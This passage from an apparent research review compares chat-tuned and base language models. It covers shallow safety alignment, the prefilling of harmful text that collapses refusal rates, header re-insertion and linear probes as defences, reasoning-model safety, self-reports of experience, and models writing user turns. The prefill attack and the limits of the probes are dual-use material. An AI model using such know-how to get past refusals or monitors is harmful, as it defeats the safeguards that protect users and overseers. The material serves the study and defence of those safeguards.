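D_k = D_KL( p_chat(· | x, y_1 … y_{k−1}) ‖ p_base(· | x, y_1 … y_{k−1}) )

Here x is the request and y_1 … y_{k−1} is the part of the harmful answer already written. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, D_k was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat-tuned model predicted the next token much as its base model did. If chat training had made the model averse to harmful text in general, D_k would have stayed high throughout the answer.

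Some of this drop is probably unrelated to safety. Later words in any answer are easier to predict from the preceding text, so two models' predictions tend to become more similar as the answer goes on. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that others had noticed similar patterns across token positions. The curve is suggestive, but their second experiment is stronger evidence.

They made the base models begin their replies with a refusal phrase and let them carry on. A GPT-4 judge then scored the share of harmful outputs:

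| Model | Base, free to begin as it likes | Base, five different refusal openings | Chat-tuned, free to begin as it likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% | 2.1% |

Starting the reply with a few words of refusal closed most of the safety gap between a base model and a chat-tuned one. Text that opens with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions, and any model of ordinary language will have learned this. Chat training could therefore get nearly all of the measured safety by teaching a model to produce those few words. The chat-tuned models do rely on them heavily. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

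Conversely, the chat-tuned models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as more of a harmful answer was prefilled in their reply.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in training. People who write example replies don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward applies to the model's own replies, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful beginnings that would be penalized. A half-written harmful answer after an assistant header is therefore outside D, the set of contexts that chat training covers (see the last section), even though the template is intact.

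*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares two versions of a model, both fine-tuned on safety replies that explain why a request is a problem. In the second version's training data, every such reply began with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase that has nothing to do with safety. That version refused harmless requests more often than the first, apparently because it had come to associate the opening with refusing.

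The effect varies in strength between model families. *SORRY-Bench* found that when replies already began with a short agreement, Llama models complied with about 50% more unsafe instructions, but Gemma complied with only 19% more.

Shallow alignment is a problem for the simple gate hypothesis. If the template's presence were enough to switch the assistant on, refusal would last as long as the template was there, but it can fail partway through a reply. Two narrower explanations fit this result. Refusal might be available only right after the header. Or harmful words already in the reply might work as evidence about the author, so that after enough words a cautious assistant would never have written, the network continues as the kind of writer who would.

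### Re-inserting the assistant header

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured how far refusal falls as the harmful part of a reply gets longer. Models including OpenAI's gpt-oss refused nearly 100% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, but fewer than 10% once the reply contained 25 tokens of harmful text, about a sentence. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model from Anthropic, fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens.

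Then they placed the assistant header in the middle of the reply, as though the assistant were starting a new turn, and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contained a refusal, the software stopped the reply and returned the refusal. If not, it discarded the extra tokens and continued the original reply. On most well-aligned models, this restored the refusal rate to above 95% at every depth they tried. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

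The most detailed results are for Gemma-2-9B-IT, the chat-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused after 500 tokens of harmful text, for each of four sets of requests.

| Condition | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Extra training to refuse mid-reply | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
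| Model asked whether its reply was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Assistant header re-inserted | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Linear probe on the re-inserted header | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The second row shows the remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed, training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. With this training, the model refuses at a wider range of positions, though still less often deeper into the reply. But 50 steps of ordinary instruction tuning on harmless data cut the refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

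The refusals counted in the table's last row are detections by a probe, not refusals by the model. The probe is a logistic regression that classifies the network's internal state at a header token as "harmful" or "benign". If it outputs "harmful", software stops the reply.

#### How good are the probes?

To train the probes, Zhang and colleagues collected about 22,000 benign conversations and 11,000 harmful ones and cut each reply at 500 tokens. Every 25 tokens, they briefly inserted the header and recorded the model's internal state at one of the header's tokens. This gave 600,000 examples for training and 60,000 for validation. Probes on header tokens exceeded 99.5% accuracy across the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. Probes on the last word the model had generated were consistently less accurate. The word "assistant" was often the best single token to probe,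 and any header token was far better than a line break.

The harmful texts all came from one GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave, and the benign texts came from elsewhere. A probe could therefore reach a very high score partly by recognizing that model's writing style. The harmful replies in the 500-token test came from the same model, so that test can't rule out this explanation.

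Two other results make it unlikely that style alone explains the probes' performance. Zhang and colleagues tested the probes on replies that the target models wrote themselves under four automated attacks. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the probe cut the attacks' success rate from over 50% to 2%. It also raised few false alarms. It stopped 0.4% of replies on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and between 0% and 1.8% on seven standard benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

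### Safety knowledge or a start-of-turn cue

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have an innate sense of harmfulness that persists throughout a reply, and that re-inserting the header unlocks it. The experiment also supports a more modest interpretation, in which chat training taught the model to refuse right after a header when the preceding text is harmful, and re-inserting the header recreates that situation. In that case, the model might assess the text for harm only when the header appears, without having tracked harm while it wrote.

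Several findings favor the modest interpretation. Re-insertion works best on models that already refuse most strongly, as one would expect if it replays a trained response. Zhang and colleagues also traced a handful of refusal-linked features in Gemma 2 on one harmful example. The features were almost inactive through the harmful text and became active at the inserted header, mostly at the role name and the line break after it. This pattern is consistent with the header triggering a trained response, though it comes from a single example and the tool used to find the features was built for the Gemma 2 base model. It also fits the view of Leong and colleagues that the safety of aligned models depends heavily on the template region.

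However, models seem to retain information about harm even when they don't refuse. In the DeepSeek model, re-inserting the header often failed to restore refusal, but a probe at the same header still detected nearly all the harmful text. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-IT on harmful data, the probe still detected about 90% of harmful replies. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found in four models that the internal signal of harm was as strong when refusal failed as when it worked. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) argues more generally that representations of right and wrong form during pretraining and survive later training, but that the decision to refuse uses only a small part of them.

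These findings are compatible if a network can carry information that a text is harmful without that information affecting the next word. Chat training would then connect the information to refusal, mostly at the start of a turn. This seems the most likely account of the evidence, but it is still too strong to say that the information is "present throughout". The probes read the network after it had processed the header, and probes at ordinary words did worse. The experiment shows that the text so far contains enough for the network to work out that it is harmful as soon as a header arrives.

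It is also unclear whether chat training gave the header this role, because *Any-Depth Alignment* tested only chat-tuned models. If probes were equally accurate on a base model given speaker labels in ordinary words, then the header would just be a convenient place to detect something the model had learned in pretraining, and only the refusal would be due to chat training. The paper also lacks a test that interrupts the reply without adding a header. Asking Gemma whether its last reply was harmful worked slightly better than inserting the header, but the question begins a new exchange and so adds a new assistant turn.

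A company that runs a model on its own servers can insert headers or run probes as the reply streams out, and each probe check adds about 25 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone running an open model can leave out the headers and probes.

### Thinking blocks and safety

Models that reason before replying write a long stretch of text between the header and the answer. This might make safety depend less on the first few tokens, because the model has many chances to reconsider. It might also make the model less safe, since the reasoning can gradually lead to a harmful answer.

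In the most-tested open reasoning models, the second effect seems to be stronger unless the models get special training. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) cite surveys in which DeepSeek-R1 and similar models were more vulnerable than ordinary chat models, and other work in which removing the thinking made such models safer but ruined their reasoning. Kim and Jin's team split a reasoning model's thinking into segments and labeled each one as a question the model asks itself, a safe statement, a harmful statement or neutral. Self-questions, such as whether a request breaks a safety policy, were common before safe answers and almost absent before unsafe ones. They were also the segments most likely to lead directly to a safe statement.

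Because that is only a correlation, they also tested an intervention. Their software inserted a short safety reminder into the model's thinking whenever its next-token probabilities became very concentrated, which they took as a sign that its course was set. They compared this with SafeChain, a 2025 method that fine-tunes reasoning models on safety examples written as chains of reasoning. The table shows the share of replies to JailbreakBench that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled safe.

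| Model | As released | After SafeChain training | With reminders in the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 53% | 74% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67% | 83% | 98% |

The reminders shift the model toward safe answers partway through its own text, even though they contain no header and don't start a new turn. A start-of-turn cue like the one in the header experiment is therefore not the only thing that can cause this shift. But a reminder explicitly mentions the safety issue and the header doesn't, so part of the reminder's effect may come from its content. DeepSeek-R1's training also made it normal for the model to reconsider inside a thinking block, which is rare in the middle of an ordinary answer.

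SafeChain helped less than the reminders did, which suggests that training on reasoned safety examples doesn't reliably produce the self-questions when they matter. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) reached a similar view from a larger experiment. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model, the teacher, gets a harmful request along with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and a reply. Developers then train a student model on the reasoning and reply without the policy, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy itself. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six student models on the output of seven teachers.

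The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, often after sensible reasoning. A bigger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each request, many requests that had gotten an unsafe reply on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe replies also resembled what the student would have written before this training, both in token probabilities and in internal state. Picking the reply least like the earlier model's cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but somewhat lowered scores in mathematics and general knowledge.

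Pathmanathan and Huang's result shows that the new training adds a tendency without replacing the old one, and that either may determine the response on a given try. They attribute the unsafe behavior to the "base model", but their student models, such as Qwen2.5-Instruct, were already chat-tuned. The old behavior is therefore that of an earlier assistant, and the result doesn't show a raw text predictor underneath.

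*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) partly supports the idea that reasoning-based training makes refusal depend less on the opening tokens. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, using plain example replies, examples with reasoning that justifies the decision, or preference tuning. Training with reasoning produced a distinct kind of internal refusal computation in all three models. However, no method had all three properties they wanted: refusal that doesn't rest on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behavior that small edits can correct.

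A different internal computation isn't necessarily a less shallow one. A direct test would measure refusal at increasing depths, as Zhang and colleagues did, in models that differ only in whether their safety training included reasoning. The closest available result is for gpt-oss, which reasons before it answers and still lost most of its refusals after 25 tokens. But the header that Zhang and colleagues list for it opens the "final" channel, so the test probably gave the model no chance to reason about the request. If so, safety that a model has learned to reach by reasoning depends on the part of the template where the reasoning happens.

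## Behavioral tests of self-description and choices with the template on and off

Chat training changes both what a model refuses and how it describes itself. If a user asks a typical assistant how it feels, it answers that it is an AI and has no feelings. These denials are easier to score than compliance with harmful requests, because they use similar words in every format and a judge can recognize them even in a rambling continuation.

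Jędrzej Maczan, an independent researcher, counted them in *As a Language Model*. He tested eight base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and their chat-tuned versions: three Llama models, three Qwen 2.5 models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. He ran the base models only in plain format, and the chat-tuned models both in plain format and with their templates. This covers three of the four cells described earlier.

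Maczan wrote 40 prompts, ten of each of four types. The first type invited the model to talk about itself, for example by describing the computation behind its reply. The second consisted of unusual requests, such as explaining itself to aliens who have no concept of software. The third left the content open, and the fourth, a control, consisted of ordinary knowledge questions, such as how a combustion engine works. Maczan collected ten replies to each prompt in each condition, 9,600 in total.

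Claude Opus 4.8 then marked whether each reply contained a disclaimer (a denial of inner experience, or a statement of the model's limits) and whether it contained a claim of experience, such as "I feel" or "I wonder". It also rated how strongly the model referred to itself, from 0 to 2. Maczan labeled 87 replies by hand to check the judge. Agreement was 1.00 for disclaimers and 0.88 for self-reference, where 1 is perfect. He gives no figure for claims of experience, which are probably the hardest to judge because a vague poetic self-description can count as one.

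### Disclaimers and claims of experience

The table shows the results for the prompts that asked models about themselves, averaged over the eight pairs. As before, W is the change without the template and G is the further change from adding the template.

| Share of replies with | Base, plain | Chat-tuned, plain | Chat-tuned, template | W | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% | +24 points | +17 points |
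| a claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% | +9.5 points | −14 points |

For disclaimers, the total change T is 41 points, so G/T is 17/41, or about 0.41. Removing the template eliminates about two-fifths of the combined effect of chat training and the template. In plain format, the chat-tuned models' disclaimer rate was 36%, between the 12% expected if the template were a strict gate and the 53% expected if the behavior were a purely global trait. Maczan's description of the template as a switch is therefore too strong for disclaimers.

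Some of the 24 points in W may have little to do with how a model describes itself. A base model that receives a bare question often continues with something other than an answer, and a reply with no first-person statements can't contain a disclaimer. Chat training teaches models to answer questions, which would raise the number of disclaimers even if it taught them nothing about feelings. The base models referred to themselves much less, with an average score of 0.72 against 1.27 for the chat-tuned models in plain format.

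The claims of experience are a bigger problem for the gate hypothesis. The chat-tuned models almost never made such claims with the template, but without it they made them nearly three times as often as their base models, so removing the template did not restore the base models' behavior. W and G have opposite signs here, so G/T is about 3.1 and can't be read as a share.

When Gemma 2 9B was asked with the template what it feels like to be itself, it replied that as a large language model it has no feelings or personal experiences. In plain format, it wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" and added "They call me AI." It still described itself as an AI without the template, but as a different kind of AI.

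This fits the evidence hypothesis fairly well. With no speaker labels, a question about what it feels like to be you could open an interview, a poem or a science fiction story, and an AI in a story is much more likely to have feelings than one in a product. But the study can't confirm this, because Maczan did not test whether the disclaimers return when the speakers are labeled in ordinary words. Gemma is also unusual. It claimed experience in 10% of replies even with its template, while the average over eight models was about 1%, so the other seven almost never did.

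### How the split depends on the prompt

The self-reference scores let us compare prompt types. G/T varies a lot between them:

| Prompt type | Base, plain | Chat-tuned, plain | Chat-tuned, template | G/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the model | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| Unusual request | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 0.80 |
| Open, no request | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Knowledge question | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 | none |

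When a prompt asks about the model, the request itself brings up the subject, and chat-tuned models talk about themselves fairly often in either format. When the prompt asks for nothing in particular, almost all of the self-reference depends on the template. In plain format the chat-tuned models wrote about themselves hardly more than the base models did. A researcher who used only the open prompts would conclude that talking about oneself is a gated trait, and one who used only the direct questions would find that about half of it is. (The ratio for knowledge questions is meaningless because all three scores are close to zero.)

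### Restoring disclaimers without the template

For each model pair, Maczan also averaged the activations at a middle layer over all replies to the self-reference prompts, which gave one point per condition. He then measured how far the plain-format condition fell along the line from the base model's point to the point for the chat-tuned model with its template. It fell between the other two points in all eight pairs, on average 38% of the way from base to template.

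The plain condition's disclaimer rate of 36% is 59% of the way from 12% to 53%. Removing the template therefore moves a chat-tuned model further back toward its base model when measured by internal state than when measured by disclaimers. However, the line between the two ends reflects everything that differs between them, including the topic and style of the replies, and Maczan treats the result as supporting evidence only. A position on the line also doesn't show movement away from it, which matters because the rate of claims of experience in plain format lies outside the range between the other two conditions.

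He then tried to produce disclaimers directly. In three chat-tuned models, he computed an activation direction, the average internal state when a model was disclaiming minus the average when it was not. Other researchers had found directions for refusal in the same way. He added the disclaimer direction at the middle layer for every token the model generated.

| Model | Plain | Plain, direction added | Template | Template, direction subtracted |
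|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 65% |

With the direction added, models in plain format disclaimed at least as often as they did with the template. Maczan concludes that the template acts internally like adding a fixed vector.

The experiment supports a weaker claim. It shows that this vector is enough to produce disclaimers, which a vector that separates disclaiming from not disclaiming should do in any format. It does not establish whether the template produces them in the same way. The close match for Llama and Gemma also depends on the steering strength. Maczan tried several strengths and chose 2, which had a large effect and made under 1% of replies incoherent. With the template on, a strength of 1 barely changed the disclaimer rate (55% against 54% without steering), and a strength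 of 3 made 15% of replies incoherent. Some strength in between was likely to produce a rate near the template's.

The last column shows the reverse test, in which the vector is subtracted with the template on. If the template acted only through this vector, subtracting the right amount should bring a model down to its plain-format rate. Qwen came close to that rate, Llama fell below it, and Gemma stayed 13 points above it. Testing a single strength can't show whether the template acts only through this vector, but its effect does not appear to match adding the same amount of the vector in every model.

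As a control, Maczan added a random vector of the same length as the disclaimer direction. It had no meaningful effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 points, more than the 10-point drop from subtracting the disclaimer direction itself. He has no explanation for this. The subtraction result for Qwen is therefore very weak evidence. The 30-point increase from adding the direction with the template on is harder to dismiss, because the random vector had the opposite effect.

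Claims of experience have their own direction, whose cosine similarity to the disclaimer direction was between 0.17 and 0.44 in the three models (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). Adding this direction made such claims more frequent in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, which made too few claims for a clean direction to be estimated. When Maczan steered disclaimers down, claims of experience mostly did not rise. The template therefore seems to affect two separate behaviors, denying feelings and claiming them.

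These results have several limitations. The largest model has 9 billion parameters, and six of the eight pairs come from two families. Each prompt type has only ten prompts, and a single judge model scored everything. For the three Qwen 2.5 models, G may also include the effect of the template's default system message.

The more serious gap is the missing fourth cell, the base model with the template. Without it, nobody can tell how many of the 17 points in G are due to chat training.

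### Predicting what people choose

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did fill all four cells, but for a very different behavior. They tested how well language models predict the choices people make in games. They used 120 pairs of base and chat-tuned models from 23 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, a much wider range of sizes than Maczan's.

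The data were 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and the person accepts or rejects each offer. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to buy from a seller who profits from every sale and may lie about quality. The other games were a price negotiation and two classic games of cooperation and coordination, each played for ten rounds.

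For each decision, the model received the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far. The prompt ended partway through a line of structured data, at the exact spot where the decision belongs. The researchers did not let the model write anything. They read off the probabilities it gave to the possible decision words and rescaled them to add up to one:

p_accept = p(accept) / Σ_d p(d)

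Here d runs over all the decision words. Shapira and colleagues then computed the correlation between these probabilities and what the people did. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation won. This avoids most of the scoring problems in the refusal studies, since a model cannot give a rambling answer. The team also excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, and pairs in which both models predicted poorly.

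| Base model's format | Chat-tuned model's format | Base wins per chat-tuned win | Base model's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Template | 9.7 | 91% |
| Plain | Plain | 5.0 | 83% |
| Template | Template | 5.3 | 84% |

The base models did much better than the chat-tuned ones, whichever format the two shared. The gaps in correlation were sometimes large. In the bargaining game, Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions as a base model and −0.03 as a chat-tuned one. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the weights, not the format, and this seems mostly right.

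Their controls also suggest that the template had a smaller effect on each model. When both models used the template, the base model's share of wins against the chat-tuned model fell from 91% to 84%. When neither used it, the chat-tuned model's share rose from 9% to 17%. The template apparently made both kinds of model somewhat worse at predicting people. Since this included base models, some of the effect didn't depend on chat training.

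These estimates are rough. Win ratios are not correlations, and Shapira and colleagues give no correlations for the two crossed cells, so we can't work out W and G in points. The filters may also have removed different pairs from each comparison. Without any filter, the ratio in the first row drops from 9.7 to 3.8.

The researchers also tested whether describing a different kind of person could make up for the chat training. They rewrote the instructions to ask for a selfish player, an emotional one, a novice, an expert, or simply what a human would do. In the two games where they tested this, base models still won 94% to 97% of comparisons. Under the evidence hypothesis, strong hints about the decision-maker should move the chat-tuned model at least part of the way back. These hints were only a sentence or so long, and a chat-tuned model asked to be selfish may produce an assistant's idea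 of selfishness. Still, this behavior looks much closer to a global trait than self-description does.

Chat-tuned models were better predictors in simpler situations. They won 62 of 90 comparisons on choices between two lotteries and 57 of 71 on games played only once. In the bargaining game, they won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues argue that chat training shifts a model's predictions toward how people ought to behave. That helps when people behave as textbooks prescribe and hurts once they start to retaliate or build a reputation. The lottery result is more reliable than the result for games played once, because the appendix lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model on those games, so even the better models predicted them poorly.

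### Accuracy and confident errors

Many comparisons change both the weights and the format, so a difference in accuracy could come from either. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that kept the model fixed and only added or removed the template.

*The Powerless Noise* (2026) compared question answering with the template on and off, using prompts with and without documents. With no documents, the template raised a Llama 3 model's accuracy from 14.6% to 67.5%. With 14 documents, it lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 35.2%. Much of this difference came from another setting, the maximum number of tokens. When the researchers also changed that setting, accuracy with the template was 77.7% without documents and 80.8% with 14. For Llama 2 without documents, the same change raised accuracy with the template from 9.1% to 54.7%.

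A template could change a model's score without changing its ability if it affects whether the model states its answer in a form that the scoring program recognizes. In a related case, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, re-examined a small network that picks which of a language model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. The network had appeared to improve the model's answers, but they found that its gain in the original setup came only from repairing the answers' format.

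The template can also hide how closely two models are related. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned the replies of 305 models into numerical fingerprints and trained a classifier to detect which pairs were related, for example by fine-tuning. Leaving out the chat template raised the classifier's accuracy by 1 to 3 points, and they recommend plain format as the fairer way to compare chat-tuned models with base models. This agrees with Maczan's finding that plain format moves a chat-tuned model toward its base model. The evidence is thin, however, because the test set had only about 33 pairs, so one pair changes the accuracy by about 3 points.

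In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors, which they define as wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Their main comparison changes both the weights and the format. On 22,267 factual questions, five base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, while their chat-tuned versions with templates made between 560 and 2,061. The chat-tuned versions were also 8 to 11 points less accurate.

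For three model families they also ran the chat-tuned model on the same bare prompts as the base model, which allows the decomposition:

| Model | Base, plain | Chat-tuned, plain | Chat-tuned, template | G/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 0.66 |

In LLaMA and Qwen, most of the added confident errors disappear when the template is removed, so the counts for these models don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence. The disagreement arises because they compare ratios rather than the number of errors added. The base LLaMA model makes 18 confident errors, and the chat-tuned model in plain format makes 108, six times as many. The template multiplies the count by almost six again, but this adds 529 errors, compared with the 90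 added by the change in weights.

Measured as ratios, the weights matter about as much as the template for LLaMA and more than the template for the other two models. Measured by the number of errors, the template adds more than the weights in two of the three models. Someone who relies on a model's confidence to decide which answers to check would care mostly about the number of errors.

The two sets of figures also don't match. Qwen3-8B with its template makes 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison but 924 here. The direction of the effect is probably reliable, but the exact shares are not.

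### What a self-report is evidence of

Researchers use models' statements about themselves to study what the models know about their own situation, and some cite them in debates about whether AI systems have experiences or deserve moral consideration. Almost anyone who collects such statements through an ordinary chat interface collects them with the template on.

About 1% of replies from Maczan's eight chat-tuned models contained a claim of experience when he used their templates, compared with 15% in plain format. A researcher who used only the templates might report that the models consistently deny having an inner life. The weights are identical in both formats, so the difference can't come from replies that simply describe a fixed property of the weights.

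Treating the plain-format replies as more honest would be just as wrong. Without the template, the model has fewer clues about who is writing, and much of what people have written about thinking machines is fiction. The base models, which had no chat training to teach them to hide anything, claimed experience in only 5.5% of replies.

Maczan concludes more broadly that a model's self-description is not a fact about the model, which goes further than his data support. A change in the report between formats doesn't prove that either version is false. He also measured different internal states in the two formats, so a report about the model's current state could in principle be accurate in both. The tendency to deny feelings after an assistant header is itself a fact about the network, even if the denial is not evidence about feelings.

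Researchers can't check a model's reports about its feelings against a known answer, but they can check some other self-reports. Maczan cites work by Binder and colleagues (2024), who found that models can predict their own behavior after fine-tuning better than other models can, and by Lindsey (2026), who planted concepts in a model's internal state and found that it could sometimes detect and name them. Running the same tests with the template on and off would show whether the format changes only how a model describes itself or also how accurate its descriptions are.

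## What chat-tuned models write in the user's turn

Removing the template changes several things at once. A more controlled experiment keeps the weights and template fixed and changes only the role token. The sequence ends with a user header instead of an assistant header, and the model writes the user's next message.

A trait that belongs to the assistant as a character should disappear when the network writes another character's words, while a trait of the whole network should affect the user's words too. Chat training gives the network little direct guidance on writing the user's turn, because the loss usually masks the user's text.

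The design suits only some traits. Refusal tests don't carry over to the user's turn, because a user asks for things and has nothing to refuse. Researchers have studied whether a chat-tuned model can write as a user at all. They have also studied traits that either speaker could show, such as keeping a secret or preferring one task to another.

### Writing the first message

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) produced training data by giving chat-tuned Llama 3 models only the tokens that open a user's turn. The models wrote complete and varied requests. The researchers then had the same models answer them, and collected 4 million pairs of requests and replies. Over half of the requests from the 70-billion-parameter model were for information, and most of the rest concerned creative writing, advice, planning or mathematics. A safety classifier flagged under 1% of the data as potentially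 harmful.

According to Xu and colleagues, this works even on models whose developers masked the user's text from the training loss. They suggest that the models memorized roughly what instructions look like. Masking doesn't rule this out, because training on the reply still changes how the network processes the user's message.

At the start of a conversation, the user header is enough to make these models write something other than an assistant's reply. In later turns, the models sometimes stopped writing as the user, especially the 8-billion-parameter one, so the researchers added a system message to keep them in the role. The first message is easier because the context contains no assistant text yet.

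### Reacting to an answer

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 chat-tuned models write user messages: eight Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, the two gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7. In the self-generated setting, each model answered a benchmark question and then wrote the user's next message. The questions covered school mathematics, graduate-level science and instructions with strict formatting rules. In the held-out setting, the researchers removed the last user message from real conversations and had the model write a new one.

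A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, read each exchange and decided whether the new message reacted to something specific in it. A complaint that a cover letter was still too long counted as a genuine follow-up, while a copy of the original question did not. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 90.5% of a sample, which scores 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. For some models, the results depended heavily on the judge. In one set of real conversations, a smaller judge found that gpt-oss-120b wrote follow-ups 43% of the time, while GPT-5.4 mini put the figure at 16%.

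Genuine follow-ups were rare when the software always picked the most probable next token. On the school mathematics problems, the Qwen models' accuracy rose with size from 41.6% to 96.8%, but none of the eight models produced genuine follow-ups more than 1% of the time, and five produced none. The failures differed by model family. The table shows the main kinds of text in the user's turn, as shares of all cases in the self-generated setting.

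| Text in the user's turn | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the user's earlier message | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| Repeats or continues the assistant's answer | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Plans an answer, as the assistant would | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| Only a few tokens, or none | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

gpt-oss wrote assistant text under a user header in about 77% of cases, and GLM did so in about 66%. In one example, gpt-oss-120b opened the user's turn with the marker for its analysis channel and checked whether its previous answer met the formatting rules. In these two families, assistant behavior isn't confined to the assistant header. The Qwen models almost never wrote assistant text in the user's turn. They copied the user's question instead, often word for word, which is user text but useless as a follow-up.

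Shekkizhar and colleagues interpret a low follow-up rate as a lack of "interaction awareness", meaning that the model hasn't learned to anticipate how a user would react. They concede that there are other possible explanations. Developers may have trained the models mostly on single exchanges, in which a user header always introduces a fresh question, or the token that ends the assistant's turn may have come to mark the end of the conversation. They argue that the end-of-turn token doesn't fully explain the low rates, because follow-up rates vary within the Qwen family, whose models share a template.

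#### Sampling, size and interrupted answers

The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, with 0 meaning never. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3.5-27B's follow-up rate from 0% to 22% on the school mathematics problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on the hardest science questions. GLM-4.7's rate rose by similar amounts. The larger gpt-oss model stayed at 0.1% on the mathematics problems, but the smaller one reached 47% on the science questions.

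Model size did not predict how often a model wrote follow-ups. At temperature 1, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote follow-ups to the science questions about three times as often as the 397-billion-parameter one. The smallest Qwen model answered only 23.6% of these four-option questions correctly, no better than guessing, yet wrote follow-ups in 32.3% of cases at temperature 0.7, so a model evidently needs little understanding of the subject to write like a user.

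The researchers also cut off the end of the assistant's answer. This raised GLM-4.7's follow-up rate on the mathematics problems from 1% to 55% and gpt-oss-120b's from 0% to 24.2%, often because the user's turn now contained a request to finish the answer. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 0%. The exact rates for gpt-oss may be unreliable, because two tables in the paper give 1.0% and 20.7% for what seems to be the same test of gpt-oss-20b.

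#### Training on the assistant's turns alone

The follow-up rate also changed after training that never scored the user's text. Shekkizhar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 multi-turn examples of collaborative mathematics, computing the loss only on the assistant's turns. They also trained a version with reinforcement learning that rewarded good collaboration.

| Qwen3.5-2B | Mathematics accuracy | Follow-ups, formatting tasks | Follow-ups, hardest science questions | Follow-ups, real health conversations |
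|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% |

Training the assistant therefore also changed what the model writes in the user's turn. Supervised fine-tuning produced large gains but greatly reduced accuracy, so part of the effect could come from damage to the model's tendency to copy the question, which higher temperatures also weaken. The gain from reinforcement learning was smaller but is easier to trust because accuracy rose.

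The last column also shows that the released model wrote follow-ups in over a third of real health conversations, but almost never after its own benchmark answers. Those near-zero rates are partly due to the questions, because a user has little to say after a benchmark question with a final answer.

The study did not include base models, so readers cannot tell whether chat training weakened the ability to write as a user or whether the pretrained network would have done just as badly under an unfamiliar header.

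### Telling an assistant to play the user

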